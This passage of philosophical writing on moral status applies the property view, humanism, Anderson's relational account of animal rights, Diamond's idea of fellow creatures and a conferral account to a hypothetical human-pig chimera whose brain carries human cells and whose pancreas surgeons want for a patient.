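*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* points out that some human-animal chimeras cause no moral difficulty. A woman with a pig's valve in her heart is technically a chimera, and a mouse that carries a human cancer gene is one in a loose sense. Almost everyone would treat them like any other woman or mouse.

Suppose researchers put human stem cells into a pig embryo to grow a pancreas for a patient, and some of the cells end up in the brain. When the pig grows up, it can solve puzzles that other pigs can't, and it tries to get its keepers' attention when they leave. The surgeons want to kill it for the pancreas, but the patient could wait a few months for another donor.

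The bioethicists Jason Robert and Françoise Baylis thought the moral confusion such beings would cause was an important reason not to create them. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* replies that we already live with a good deal of moral confusion, for example about fetuses and people in a persistent vegetative state. In any case, the pig already exists, so the committee can't avoid the problem.

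The **property view** is far more useful here than it was for Ruth's companion. The pig has a nervous system like other mammals' and nobody trained it to sound sad, so its behaviour is good evidence about its mind. The committee should delay the operation and have someone study the pig. The number of human cells matters only if it affects what the pig can think and feel. If the pig had the mind of a ten-year-old, like McMahan's superchimp, killing it would be as wrong as killing a child. The decision is harder if the pig's mind is somewhere between an ordinary pig's and a child's. McMahan has suggested an intermediate moral status for human infants and the more intelligent animals. The committee could give the pig that status, but it would still need a rule for weighing the pig's life against the patient's health.

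A **humanist** has to decide whether the pig is a human being. Its mother was a sow and it looks like a pig, so the ordinary concept seems to exclude it. The humanist can then allow the operation unless another principle forbids it. This becomes harder to accept as the pig's mind improves. If researchers produced a series of animals, each with a few more human cells and a slightly more human face than the last, a humanist would have to say that a special worth appears somewhere in the series. The ordinary concept doesn't specify where, because people have never needed to draw that line.

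**Anderson** writes that laboratory animals have more extensive rights than wild ones, since people have made them dependent. On her view, the pig's keepers must feed and house it, because it can live in peace with them and needs them to survive. They must also meet its behavioural needs, which for an ordinary pig include rooting in the ground for food. But meeting Anderson's conditions only makes an animal eligible for a right, so it doesn't show that the pig has a right to life that would rule out the operation. It is also unclear which behavioural needs this pig has, since Anderson judges an animal's needs partly by the normal life of its species, and no way of life is normal for this pig.

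**Diamond** would notice that the surgeons call the pig by a number and speak of "harvesting" it. To them it is a stage in producing a pancreas, not a fellow creature. Seeing it as a fellow creature would change how they treated it, and might make the operation unthinkable to some of them. Others might still operate, since Diamond's friend sees his pigs as fellow creatures and still shoots them. The keepers might also find that they couldn't eat this pig. That could mean they had begun to see it as one of us, but they could also be squeamish about eating human tissue without having any respect for the pig.

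The **conferral account** has the unexpected advantage of letting lawmakers draw a sharp line between pigs and human beings with a few pig cells, just as they set a voting age, even if nature has no such line. They could forbid killing any chimera with more than a certain share of human neurons. Until they do, Killmister's existing rule would apply, and the category of the human would include everyone whom people take to belong to *Homo sapiens*. That rule gives strange results for chimeras. It might include an animal with a child's face and a pig's mind, and would probably exclude one with a pig's face and a child's mind. To choose a better rule, lawmakers would have to consider what each animal stands to lose.

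### What is necessary to it and bad for it

Two of Anderson's conditions concern the being itself, namely whether life with humans is necessary to it and whether such a life would be bad for it. Her account therefore seems to rely on the being's own nature, even though she had argued that its rights depend on its relations.

Anderson wouldn't see this as a problem. She concludes that a creature's rights depend not only on its capacities but also on the nature of its species, its relations, and the historical circumstances of the people who deal with it. An animal's needs can also depend on its relations. For instance, a wild-born bear that has spent twenty years in a zoo may no longer be able to feed itself.

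But we can't use these conditions to determine whether a being has a good of its own. In one sense, a toaster needs electricity, and rust is bad for it. If that sense were enough, people would owe something to every appliance they brought home. So Anderson needs a narrower sense of what is good for a being, and she has to base it on what the being itself is like.

Anderson thinks it is bad for an animal to lose the chance to exercise its healthy natural skills, even if it never suffers from boredom. In a footnote, she excludes behaviour that is typical of the species but tends to injure, sicken or kill the animal, such as the sacrifices some animals make to reproduce. This exception only makes sense if an individual's good can differ from what its species typically does.

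A defender of the property view could therefore accept both conditions, but would still disagree with Anderson about whether the pig could have a right to life if peace with it were impossible.

If what is good for an individual can differ from what is typical of its species, the keepers can try to find out what is good for their pig even though no way of life is normal for it. They could give it soil to root in, puzzles to solve, other pigs and human visitors, and see which of these it returns to.
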